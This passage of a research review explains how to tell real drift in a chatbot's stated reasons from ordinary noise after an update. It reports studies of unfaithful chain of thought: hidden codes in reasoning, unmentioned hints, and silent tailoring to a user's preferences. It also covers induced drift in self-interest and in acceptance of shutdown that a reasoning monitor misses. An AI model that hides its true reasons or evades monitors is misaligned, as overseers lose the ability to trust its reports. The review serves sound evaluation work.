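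Suppose four wordings of the job reference request lead to the same rule about deceiving employers, and the fifth leads to a rule about avoiding blame that is at a distance of 0.8 from the others. D is then 0.32 and the score is 0.69. Five rules that all differ slightly, each at a distance of 0.32 from the rest, would score 0.68. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that sometimes gives a different reason from one that always gives roughly the same reason. Grouping the rules by entailment would be more likely to separate these cases.

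The published scores are now mostly of historical interest. Answer scores ranged from 0.243 for OPT-125M, a very small model, to 0.681 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 at 0.641. Rule scores ranged from 0.252 to 0.575. The companion paper, which used ten paraphrases and five models, swaps the two GPT answer scores, so it is unclear from the papers which model was more consistent. The companion paper also reports a score of 0.860 for the paraphrased questions, well above the score for any model's answers.

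The temperature experiment in *SaGE* matters more for a drift check. When the team asked a model the same question five times, its replies became less consistent as the temperature rose, but temperature made almost no difference when they asked five paraphrases. A model may therefore look consistent at low temperature only because the tester keeps using the same words.

Both papers compared their scores with human judgments. For the companion paper, three annotators used entailment labels to compare models' responses to 1,000 questions. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.696 with the score for rules and 0.561 with the score for answers. In the later paper, *SaGE*, annotators decided whether two answers to the same question meant the same, and the correlations were 0.592 for rules and 0.561 for answers. The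 score for rules had the higher correlation in both papers, though only slightly in *SaGE*. But the annotators were comparing answers, so the correlations can't show that the rules were the models' reasons.

### Details that should not matter

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, looked for small changes to a question that leave a model's answer correct but spoil its reasoning. Their method, MATCHA, has the model answer before it explains, so a mistake in the explanation can't change the answer.

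MATCHA first inserts random bits of text into the question, adding about a fifth to its length. It then replaces some of them with text more likely to disrupt the reasoning without changing the answer. To choose the replacements, it uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. A judge model rejects replacements that change the question's meaning, and another judge decides whether the new reasoning is wrong.

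In one example, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. After MATCHA inserted fragments including "amps-bal", DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16. But its explanation counted "Amps-bal" as another person with two balloons and gave a total of 18, followed by a remark that this didn't match the answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and one of commonsense questions. Among questions a model had originally answered correctly, the average share where the answer stayed correct but the reasoning was wrong ranged from 3.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 13.7% for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B, both the answer and the reasoning stayed correct in 56.1% of cases and the answer became wrong in the other 30.2%, so about one in five of the answers that stayed correct came with wrong reasoning. A second version of MATCHA leaves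 the text unchanged and slightly alters the numbers that represent it inside the model. With that version, the average share with a correct answer but wrong reasoning ranged from 5.8% to 15.2%.

The judge of the reasoning agreed with people only about 80% of the time, so its mistakes could account for much of these rates of 4% to 15%. Choosing the text carefully also mattered less than one might expect. On one set of maths problems, random insertions alone spoiled Llama-3-8B's reasoning in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

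*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses more natural edits than stray fragments of text, which few people put in their questions. It tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Changing a trivial detail, removing a sentence or adding an irrelevant one flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. But verdicts also changed on 4% to 13% of the dilemmas when the models judged the unchanged text again, so these edits may have had no effect of their own.

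Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, clearly more than repetition would explain. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it had a similar effect, flipping 22.8% on a smaller sample. A drift check should therefore keep the order of answer and reason the same for both versions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied the explanations, but only how confident they sounded, not whether a model gave the same reason after an edit.

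### Rewording the model's own reasoning

A chain of thought could contain information that readers don't notice. For example, a model rewarded for short and correct replies might learn to use certain words or punctuation as a private code that helps it reach the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by rewording the chain of thought without changing its meaning.

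The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model that couldn't see the question then reworded the first sentence of the reasoning, or the first two, and so on. The original model continued from the reworded text and gave an answer. The researchers did not just reword the whole chain of thought, because its last steps nearly always state the answer and the model would repeat it.

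If accuracy falls after the rewording, the exact phrasing was helping the model in a way that someone reading the reasoning for its meaning would miss. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost all the tasks, so the phrasing probably wasn't the source of the benefit on those tasks.

But a model that ignores its chain of thought will also pass this test. In a separate experiment, the team cut the reasoning short and asked the model for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, so rewording it could have had little effect there. On a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, so steady accuracy after rewording is much stronger evidence against a hidden code. The rewording test also measured only overall accuracy, which can stay the same when some answers become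 right and others become wrong.

Lanham and colleagues present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, since they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning. Measuring how often the rewording test catches unfaithful reasoning requires cases where the right verdict is already known. Researchers still use the test. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) includes it in a study of whether faithfulness varies with how much data exists in a language. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) rewords the longer chains of thought that newer reasoning models write. GPT-5.1 compared samples of the reworded chains with the originals and rated 92% to 98% as equivalent, so the rewording may have changed the reasoning in the remaining few.

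The test would be of limited use for the job reference, because it needs reasoning that comes before the answer, which refusals seldom include. Where such reasoning exists, a tester could run the test on the model before and after the update. If rewording lowered accuracy only after the update, the new version would be relying on something in the phrasing that its reasons don't express. An entailment judge could miss this, since the reasons might mean the same as before.

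### Stable verdicts and stable reasons

More recent models can give very consistent verdicts when a scenario is reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with their reasoning modes on and off. The 100 moral scenarios included ten pairs that described the same situation in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, a consistency of 0.90 to 1.00. With so few pairs, though, one changed verdict moves the rate by 0.10, and the true rate could differ by about 0.20.

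The models' responses also included two or three sentences of reasoning, a principle and the name of an ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological. Madur did not compare any of these across the two wordings, so the study can't show whether the reasons were as stable as the verdicts.

There is some indication that the models' reasons were less steady than their verdicts. Each model received every prompt three times in each mode. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the framework label on 4 to 22. Switching on the reasoning mode changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the label on 9% to 19%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were six labels and only two verdicts, and a model might put either of two labels on much the same reasoning. Still, it would be risky to assume from the steady verdicts that the reasons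 were equally steady.

A model can also give opposite answers with similar reasoning. In the pairs of opposite answers that Jeripity Venkata collected, only GPT-4o's reasoning was significantly less similar than in pairs with the same answer.

Other studies have found less stable answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 mostly small or older models paraphrases of factual and maths questions. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models the result on the original question differed from the most common result across its paraphrases in more than 20% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the same model gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when only the wording changed. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026)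 reports inconsistent moral judgments across very similar scenarios, even when the model was told to keep to one ethical stance. These studies measured answers or judgments, so they too leave the stability of reasons largely untested.

### Paraphrases before and after an update

In a drift check with paraphrases, the tester gives both versions of the model the same set of wordings and collects their reasons. The tester then uses an entailment judge to identify which reasons match, and calculates how often two reasons match when both come from the old version, when both come from the new version, and when one comes from each. The reasons in each pair should come from different wordings so that the three rates are comparable.

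The table gives three invented results for the job reference. Each version declines the request in all five wordings and gives one reason each time, either deceiving the employer ("deception") or taking the blame for a false document ("blame").

| Reasons given | Agreement within the old version | Agreement within the new version | Agreement between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: deception on all five wordings. New: blame on all five. | 100% | 100% | 0% |
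| Old: deception on wordings 1, 2 and 3, blame on 4 and 5. New: deception on 2, 3 and 4, blame on 1 and 5. | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Old: deception on all five. New: deception on 1, 2 and 3, blame on 4 and 5. | 100% | 40% | 60% |

If the old version's stated reason is always deception and the new version's is always blame, however the question is worded, then the update probably explains the difference.

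When both versions mix the two reasons, a tester who used only wording 1 would see the old version cite deception and the new one cite blame, and might report a complete change. With wording 4, the same tester would report the opposite change. Across all five wordings, answers from different versions match at least as often as answers from the same version, so there is no sign of drift. The tester would have to repeat each wording several times to find out whether the changes on wordings 1 and 4 are real but limited to those wordings.

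When only the new version mixes its reasons, the update has made the stated reason depend more on the phrasing. Agreement between versions would not reveal this on its own, because at 60% it is higher than in the case with no sign of drift, so the tester needs all three figures.

A simple drift score is the average agreement within versions minus the agreement between them. For the three cases, it is 100, −10 and 10 percentage points. The score understates partial changes. With many wordings, it approaches half the sum of the squared changes in each reason's share, so if 40% of the reasons moved from deception to blame, the score would be about 16 points, while the total variation distance would be 0.40, or 40 points.

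Five wordings of one request also provide less evidence than five separate requests, because the replies are related, and a statistical test has to allow for this.

The tester can't assume that both versions of the model are equally sensitive to wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each maths problem at several stages of training, with 16 attempts at each. Qwen3-4B could solve all three wordings of 26% of the problems before fine-tuning, 58% after fine-tuning and 84% at the end of training. Among problems it could solve in at least one wording, the share it couldn't solve in all three fell from 51% to 6%. Another model, DSMath-7B, showed no such improvement from the final stage of reinforcement learning.

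That study concerns correct answers to maths problems, and reasons for refusing may behave differently. If they behave similarly, an update could make a model give one of its old reasons more consistently without adding any new ones. With only one wording, that reason might look new, but the old version's replies to other wordings would show that it was already there.

### Screening the paraphrases

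All of this depends on the paraphrases having the same meaning. Bonagiri and colleagues kept only those that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic measure that is higher when the meaning is similar and the wording is different. Faghih and colleagues used a stricter procedure. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and they discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since those test very little. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the two questions ask for exactly the same information, and a small NLI classifier checked that each question entails the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the procedure's verdicts on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions.

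A few bad paraphrases can make a steady model look much less stable. On one set of maths problems, GPT-4.1's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across paraphrases in 3.09% of cases. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, this fell to 1.98%. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 2.66% to 1.35%, but Llama-3-8B's fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. The team stresses that the overall pattern stayed the same, but the apparent instability of the two GPT-4.1 models fell by a third to a half, perhaps because much of it came from faulty paraphrases. The stricter screening also left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, which could account for some of the difference.

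A paraphrase can also keep the meaning of a question but do part of the reasoning for the model. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 paraphrases, very few of which changed the meaning. But one replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to do the subtraction.

A check on reasons has a similar problem. "Write a reference that will convince the employer I worked there" requests the same false letter, and a judge might well accept it as a paraphrase. But it draws attention to the employer's false belief, so the chatbot may be more likely to give that as its reason. "Put your name to a reference for a job I never did" might prompt the chatbot to mention blame instead. The usual screening checks whether two questions call for the same answer. For a drift check, the tester should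 also check whether either question suggests a reason that the other does not.

Flawed paraphrases create false drift most easily when only one version of the model receives them. Suppose the tester writes new paraphrases for the updated model, and one asks for "a reference for a job I left off my CV". The man may actually have done that job. If the updated model writes the letter, the update will seem to have removed the old objection, when only the request has changed. The tester can prevent this by choosing one list of wordings for both versions before running either.

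Giving both versions the same list of wordings doesn't remove every problem. If one wording adds "sign it as my manager", the new version's stated reason might be about forging a signature while the old version's is still about the employer. That difference would come from a request the tester never meant to include. If the faulty wording instead led both versions to give an unusual reason, each version's reasons would agree less across wordings, and a real change elsewhere would be harder to see.

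It also helps to keep the model that writes the paraphrases out of the test, because it may respond differently to text in its own style. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit their dilemmas and left it out of their comparison for this reason. The tester should screen the paraphrases before seeing any replies. Dropping a paraphrase later because the two versions of the model gave different reasons in response to it could remove evidence of a real change.

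## How can a real change be told from ordinary variation?

The tester can conclude little from the distance of 0.35 in the job reference example without knowing how far apart two sets of replies from the old version usually are.

### Why an unchanged model varies

Part of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each next word. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B 20 or 30 times each, then divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. Thirty identical replies would give a ratio of 0.03. At temperature 0.7, nearly every reply was different. At temperature zero, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. Slightly rewording the prompts raised these ratios to 0.57 and 0.27.

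These figures count any difference in wording, so many of the differences may be harmless. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports semantic similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1 on questions about bird flu, whichever of five reasoning styles the prompt asked for. But those scores are based on embeddings, which might change little if the stated reason switched from deceiving an employer to taking the blame. Neither study shows how often an unchanged model gives a different reason, so the tester has to measure that.

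The rounding that makes replies differ even at temperature zero depends on the serving setup, meaning the hardware and software that run the model. With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the setup determines the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run of the same question "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the model picks the more likely word, so the two replies diverged there. Across 12 setups, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

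Customers of a commercial service have little control over this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server handles each request in a batch with other people's, which can affect the rounding. *BlockLock* (2026) offers a way to prevent this by fixing the batch size, but current systems generally don't do so.

A model's performance may also vary with the time of the request. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no trend, but about 20% of its variation followed daily and weekly cycles. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, though they didn't test this. The study used only one problem, so the cycles may not appear in other tasks. If they do, a tester who samples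 the old version on Sunday night and the new one on Monday morning could mistake a cycle for a real change. Alternating requests between the two versions avoids this mistake.

The scorer is another source of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety benchmark in which three models judged the replies. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. If a tester used different entailment judges for the two versions, the switch could easily look like drift.

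Finally, two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The random seed determines such things as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although some of this gap may be due to sampling. *Why2Speak* (2026) also found large differences between reinforcement learning runs and recommends repeating training before drawing conclusions about a training method.

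Whether the seed matters depends on the claim. A tester who only wants to know whether the current chatbot gives different reasons from the previous one can ignore the seed, because users get this version whichever seed produced it. But to claim that the training data caused the change, the tester needs more than one training run and a baseline to compare them with.

### An instrument that measures its own noise

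Jerry Kaplan deals with most of these problems in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). He scores models' final replies, not their rationales, so his method can be used to check for rationale drift, but his results don't apply to it. The method comes from his earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), about techniques that make models run faster.

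Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases, which makes 180 prompts per set. A third set contains 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the replies into categories, one of which counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points. (Kaplan doesn't ask the models whether they have changed, since the weights in question would also produce the answer.)

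To create drift of known strength, he fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. In some versions all the answers were correct, and in others a share of them, up to 100%, was subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training were the same in every version.

Kaplan measures drift from the control fine-tune, the version trained only on correct answers, rather than from the original model. Even training on correct medical advice changed the models. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Measuring drift from the original models would also have counted these changes as effects of the harmful advice.

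Fraser and colleagues similarly found that training a small Llama model on harmless answers written by people made it much less safe, while training it on its own answers to the same questions had far less effect. The data for a control fine-tune should therefore probably match the real training data in style as well as length. In the job reference example, a control could show whether the concern about blame came from something in the new data or would have appeared after almost any further training.

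#### The null test

In a null test, the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Kaplan had every version answer every prompt twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the differences between the two samples on self-interest averaged 0.6 points, and a typical difference was about 3 points. He calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference. If the method works, about 5% of these intervals, or 2 of the 40, should exclude zero by chance. On self-interest, 2 did, compared with 1 of 40 on accepting being stopped or modified and none on harmful requests.

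Kaplan also scored the same replies again with the same classifier and found that its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. This doesn't contradict Messing, who compared different judges rather than repeated scores from one judge. A judge can be consistently wrong, so Kaplan has to assume that the classifier's biases cancel out between versions.

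#### Counting questions instead of replies

To calculate his intervals, Kaplan draws 30 questions at random with replacement from the set of 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. He includes all the paraphrases and replies for each question drawn, then recalculates the drift. He repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual replies instead would ignore the correlation between paraphrases of the same question. In his data, that correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large.

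In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of bias, the conclusion depended on which units were treated as independent. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked GPT-4.1, under the same dated model name, how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Treating all 5,400 replies from each date as independent made the fall significant (p = 0.029, corrected for testing nine effects). But the founders had only 36 different names, and treating the names as the independent units gave a corrected p-value of 0.585.

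The nine effects taken together did change significantly in GPT-4.1, even when Facchini counted by name (p = 0.005). A repeat after another five weeks, which served as a kind of null test, gave 0.38, so the change over the year was about ten times as large as the change over those five weeks. The evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but doesn't settle whether this particular advantage shrank.

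#### How small a change could it detect?

Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift for each comparison, which is the smallest true drift the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. The measured drift has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and a true drift 0.84 standard errors above that threshold produces a significant result 80% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

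On the 30 self-interest questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their replies varied more. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

When a test finds no drift, an equivalence bound shows how much could still be there. Kaplan takes the 90% confidence interval and finds the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains it. The interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points in one comparison, giving a bound of 2.9, and from −9.2 to +0.3 in another, giving a bound of 9.2. Neither test found drift, but only the first gives much reason to believe that any drift was small.

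### Drift that appears only with reasoning off

Kaplan tested Qwen with and without the setting that lets it reason before answering. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned replies on self-interest, compared with the control fine-tune.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
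| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning mode | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen seemed almost unchanged with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the same weights gave about 30 points fewer aligned replies. A tester who checked only with reasoning on would have missed this large change, and anyone who later switched reasoning off to save money would have got the changed behaviour.

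A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% share, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when Qwen could write 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before answering. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to hide some of the drift, though less of it, but this result is uncertain. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect. His experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

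In an exploratory analysis, Kaplan had the classifier score the end of Qwen's reasoning on the self-interest questions. For the 75% version, 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers were aligned, so a monitor looking for bad intentions in the chain of thought would have found very few. However, the classifier had been checked only on answers, and it did not compare the reasons with the control's. An entailment check might have found a difference between the two sets of reasons even if both were aligned.

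Reasons given after long reasoning may drift differently from reasons given without it, so it is sensible to check any model that has a reasoning setting with the setting on and off, and to report the two results separately. Averaging over topics can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits moved by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18.

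These results come from two small models and from drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, mostly with a single training run for each harmful share. He did not test an ordinary provider update. The figures with reasoning on also compare models on different server instances, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between instances. The 1.2-point drift is well within that range, and the bound of 2.9 points doesn't account for this variation. The variation is far too small to explain the gap of roughly 30 points with reasoning off.

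### The job reference against its own noise

The total variation distance can't be negative, so it averages more than zero even on an unchanged model, where Kaplan's measure averages about zero because it can rise or fall. Suppose the old version gives its three reasons 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the shares found in the first 20 samples. Two new sets of 20 from that version would be about 0.12 apart on average. They would be 0.35 or more apart only about once in a hundred tries, so the observed distance looks like a real change.

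That calculation assumes the old version's shares are exact, but they come from just 20 replies. If the version's true mix is more even, larger distances will be more common. A permutation test doesn't require an estimate of the mix. The tester pools all 40 rationales, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and measures the distance between the groups. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains that this works because, if the two sets come from the same distribution, the labels "old" and "new" carry no information, so any other way of assigning them was equally likely.

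The 40 rationales include 25 about deception, 7 about the law and 8 about blame. Of all the ways to divide them into two groups of 20, about 5.5% give a distance of 0.35 or more. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so 20 samples per version leave some doubt even about this one question.

Other researchers have used tests like this to check whether a provider has changed a model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares short completions of 25 prompts, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities of the first token of a reply. These tests could help a tester confirm that the old version stayed the same while they were collecting its samples. But the tests respond to any change in the output, so they can't show that the stated reasons changed.

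### From one question to the model

If the tester collected 200 samples from each version for the job reference and found the same shares as in the smaller sample, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference. But the tester would still know only that the chatbot's reasons for declining *this letter* had changed.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from sampling different answers to a question from the noise of having picked these questions and not others. Applied to drift, the standard error of the average over a set of questions is

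SE = √[(σ_q² + σ_s² / K) / N]

where N is the number of questions, K is the number of samples per question, σ_q is how much the true drift varies from question to question, and σ_s is the noise from a single sample. A larger K shrinks only the second term. With one question, the standard error can never fall below σ_q, and the tester can't even estimate σ_q, because that takes at least two questions. The drift elsewhere might be 0.35 as well, or it might be zero.

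Suppose the tester adds seven more requests for false documents. For each request, they collect three sets of 20 rationales, two from the old version and one from the new. The first old set is the reference. The "excess" is the distance from the reference to the new set minus the distance from the reference to the second old set.

| Request | Old version against itself | Old against new | Excess |
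|---|---|---|---|
| Job reference | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| Sick note | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Training certificate | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Letter to a landlord | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Backdated invoice | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Parking permit | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Insurance statement | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Proof of address | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.12** | **0.22** | **+0.10** |

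More than half of the average distance between the versions is noise that the old version produces on its own.

The permutation test now treats each question as a unit. If the update changed nothing, the second old set and the new set are interchangeable, and swapping them reverses the sign of the excess. Each of the eight questions can have its sets swapped or left alone, which gives 2⁸ = 256 arrangements. The observed excesses add up to 0.80, and 7 of the 256 arrangements, including the real one, have a total at least that large. The p-value is therefore 7/256, or about 0.027, which is fairly good evidence that the reasons changed across these questions.

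*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) also flips the sign of each unit's difference at random. In the final step, however, its printed formula counts the shuffled results that are smaller than the observed one, while a p-value is calculated from those that are at least as large.

Now suppose the job reference still has an excess of 0.25, but the excesses for the other seven questions are −0.10, −0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The total is 0.25, and 78 of the 256 arrangements match or exceed it, for a p-value of 0.30, so the set as a whole gives no good evidence of drift. If the tester had only the job reference, there would be two arrangements, and the p-value could never be lower than 0.5. This test needs at least five questions to produce a p-value below 0.05.

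The same data show how precise the check is. In the first case, the standard error of the average excess is about 0.04, so the minimum detectable drift is roughly 0.11. Detecting an average drift of about 0.05 would take 32 questions. In the second case, the 90% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.10, so the tester can't rule out an average drift of 0.10, as large as the one found in the first case.

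All eight requests are for false documents, so even the first result is no evidence about how the chatbot explains its medical advice or its refusals to discuss weapons. The questions should be a fair sample of whatever the tester wants to make a claim about. If the tester wants to make claims about single questions and tests each one separately, 100 tests at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms on an unchanged model.

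### Finding the questions that changed

It is harder to tell which questions are affected by drift than to detect drift overall, because individual results vary much more than averages do. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran 28 particle physics tasks five times on each of ten unchanged models. The standard deviation of a model's average score was about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

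*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a method from clinical psychology for deciding whether a patient has really improved. Both versions of a model answer each question ten times, and the change in the share of correct answers counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 2,000 exam questions rose by only 1.6 points, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%.

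Comparing a single temperature-zero reply from each version was a poor substitute for comparing ten. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it showed (25%) were not reliable. Even with ten replies, some apparent changes may be due to chance. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance alone could produce up to 229 "reliable" improvements, compared with the 321 observed. For an update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the number of questions that got worse was no higher than chance could explain.

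Predicting which questions an update will affect would save testers a lot of work. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a signal that would identify questions the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. They studied six updates of small open models on multiple-choice, maths and programming tasks. Some signals came from one version, such as its confidence in its answer, while others compared the two versions, such as the probability each assigned to the other's answer.

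No signal worked best on every task, and combining signals seldom helped. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between the versions helped more often on harder maths and on programming. In one trial, Sheng and Lu used a signal to pick the riskiest 10% of questions and sent those back to the old version. For one update tested on school maths problems, selecting by confidence caught 40.0% of the new errors and selecting by the comparison signal caught 26.7%. For another update tested on programming problems, selecting by confidence caught none and selecting by the comparison signal caught 29.4%. The programming percentages are rough because that set had fewer than 20 new errors per update.

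Most of these signals require access to a model's internal probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. Sheng and Lu also judged each version by a single reply at temperature zero, so some of the errors they tried to predict may have been the kind of noise that Cacioli found. They scored answers rather than reasons, and nobody seems to have tested whether any signal predicts a change of reason when the answer stays the same. For now, a tester generally has to ask both versions every question several times.

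## Do stated reasons show what produced the answer?

Suppose the tester has ruled out ordinary variation, and the chatbot's stated reason for declining the job reference really has changed from deceiving the employer to taking the blame. The tester knows only that the new version writes something different. Whether this means it also reaches its refusals differently depends on how faithful its rationales are, and there is no record of a model's true reasons to compare them with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They change a question in a known way, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the rationale gives any sign of the change to the question.

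### Hints the model doesn't mention

In a hint test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the cue presumably caused the switch, so the researcher checks whether the rationale mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the new question, and their explanations gave reasons for A without mentioning the pattern.

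*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tried three kinds of hint on three smaller models, which did worse and did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers.

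Something similar could happen with the job reference. Suppose the chatbot writes such letters for most people but declines when the user's profile says he is a journalist, explaining that the letter would deceive the employer. That is true of every such letter, so it can't explain why the chatbot refused him and helped the others. An update could also make the chatbot start refusing journalists without changing the wording of its stated reason, and a comparison of stated reasons would then miss the change.

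In real use, a cue like this may appear outside the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models opinion questions along with a cue about what the user would like to hear, for example that the user is a liberal or a conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as when an AI agent looks up someone's emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

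A judge model then looked for more than a mention of the preference. It looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to it. The main measure is

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

where CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, VCR is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision to follow it, and UAR is the share of all answers that follow it silently. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the model follows silently 20% of the time.

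All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in silent following between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed cues in the user's message more often, which is not an improvement. Gema and colleagues can't explain why it matters whether a cue comes from a tool or the user's message. A second judge found the same pattern but different absolute rates, so any single figure for how often a model reports using a cue deserves little weight.

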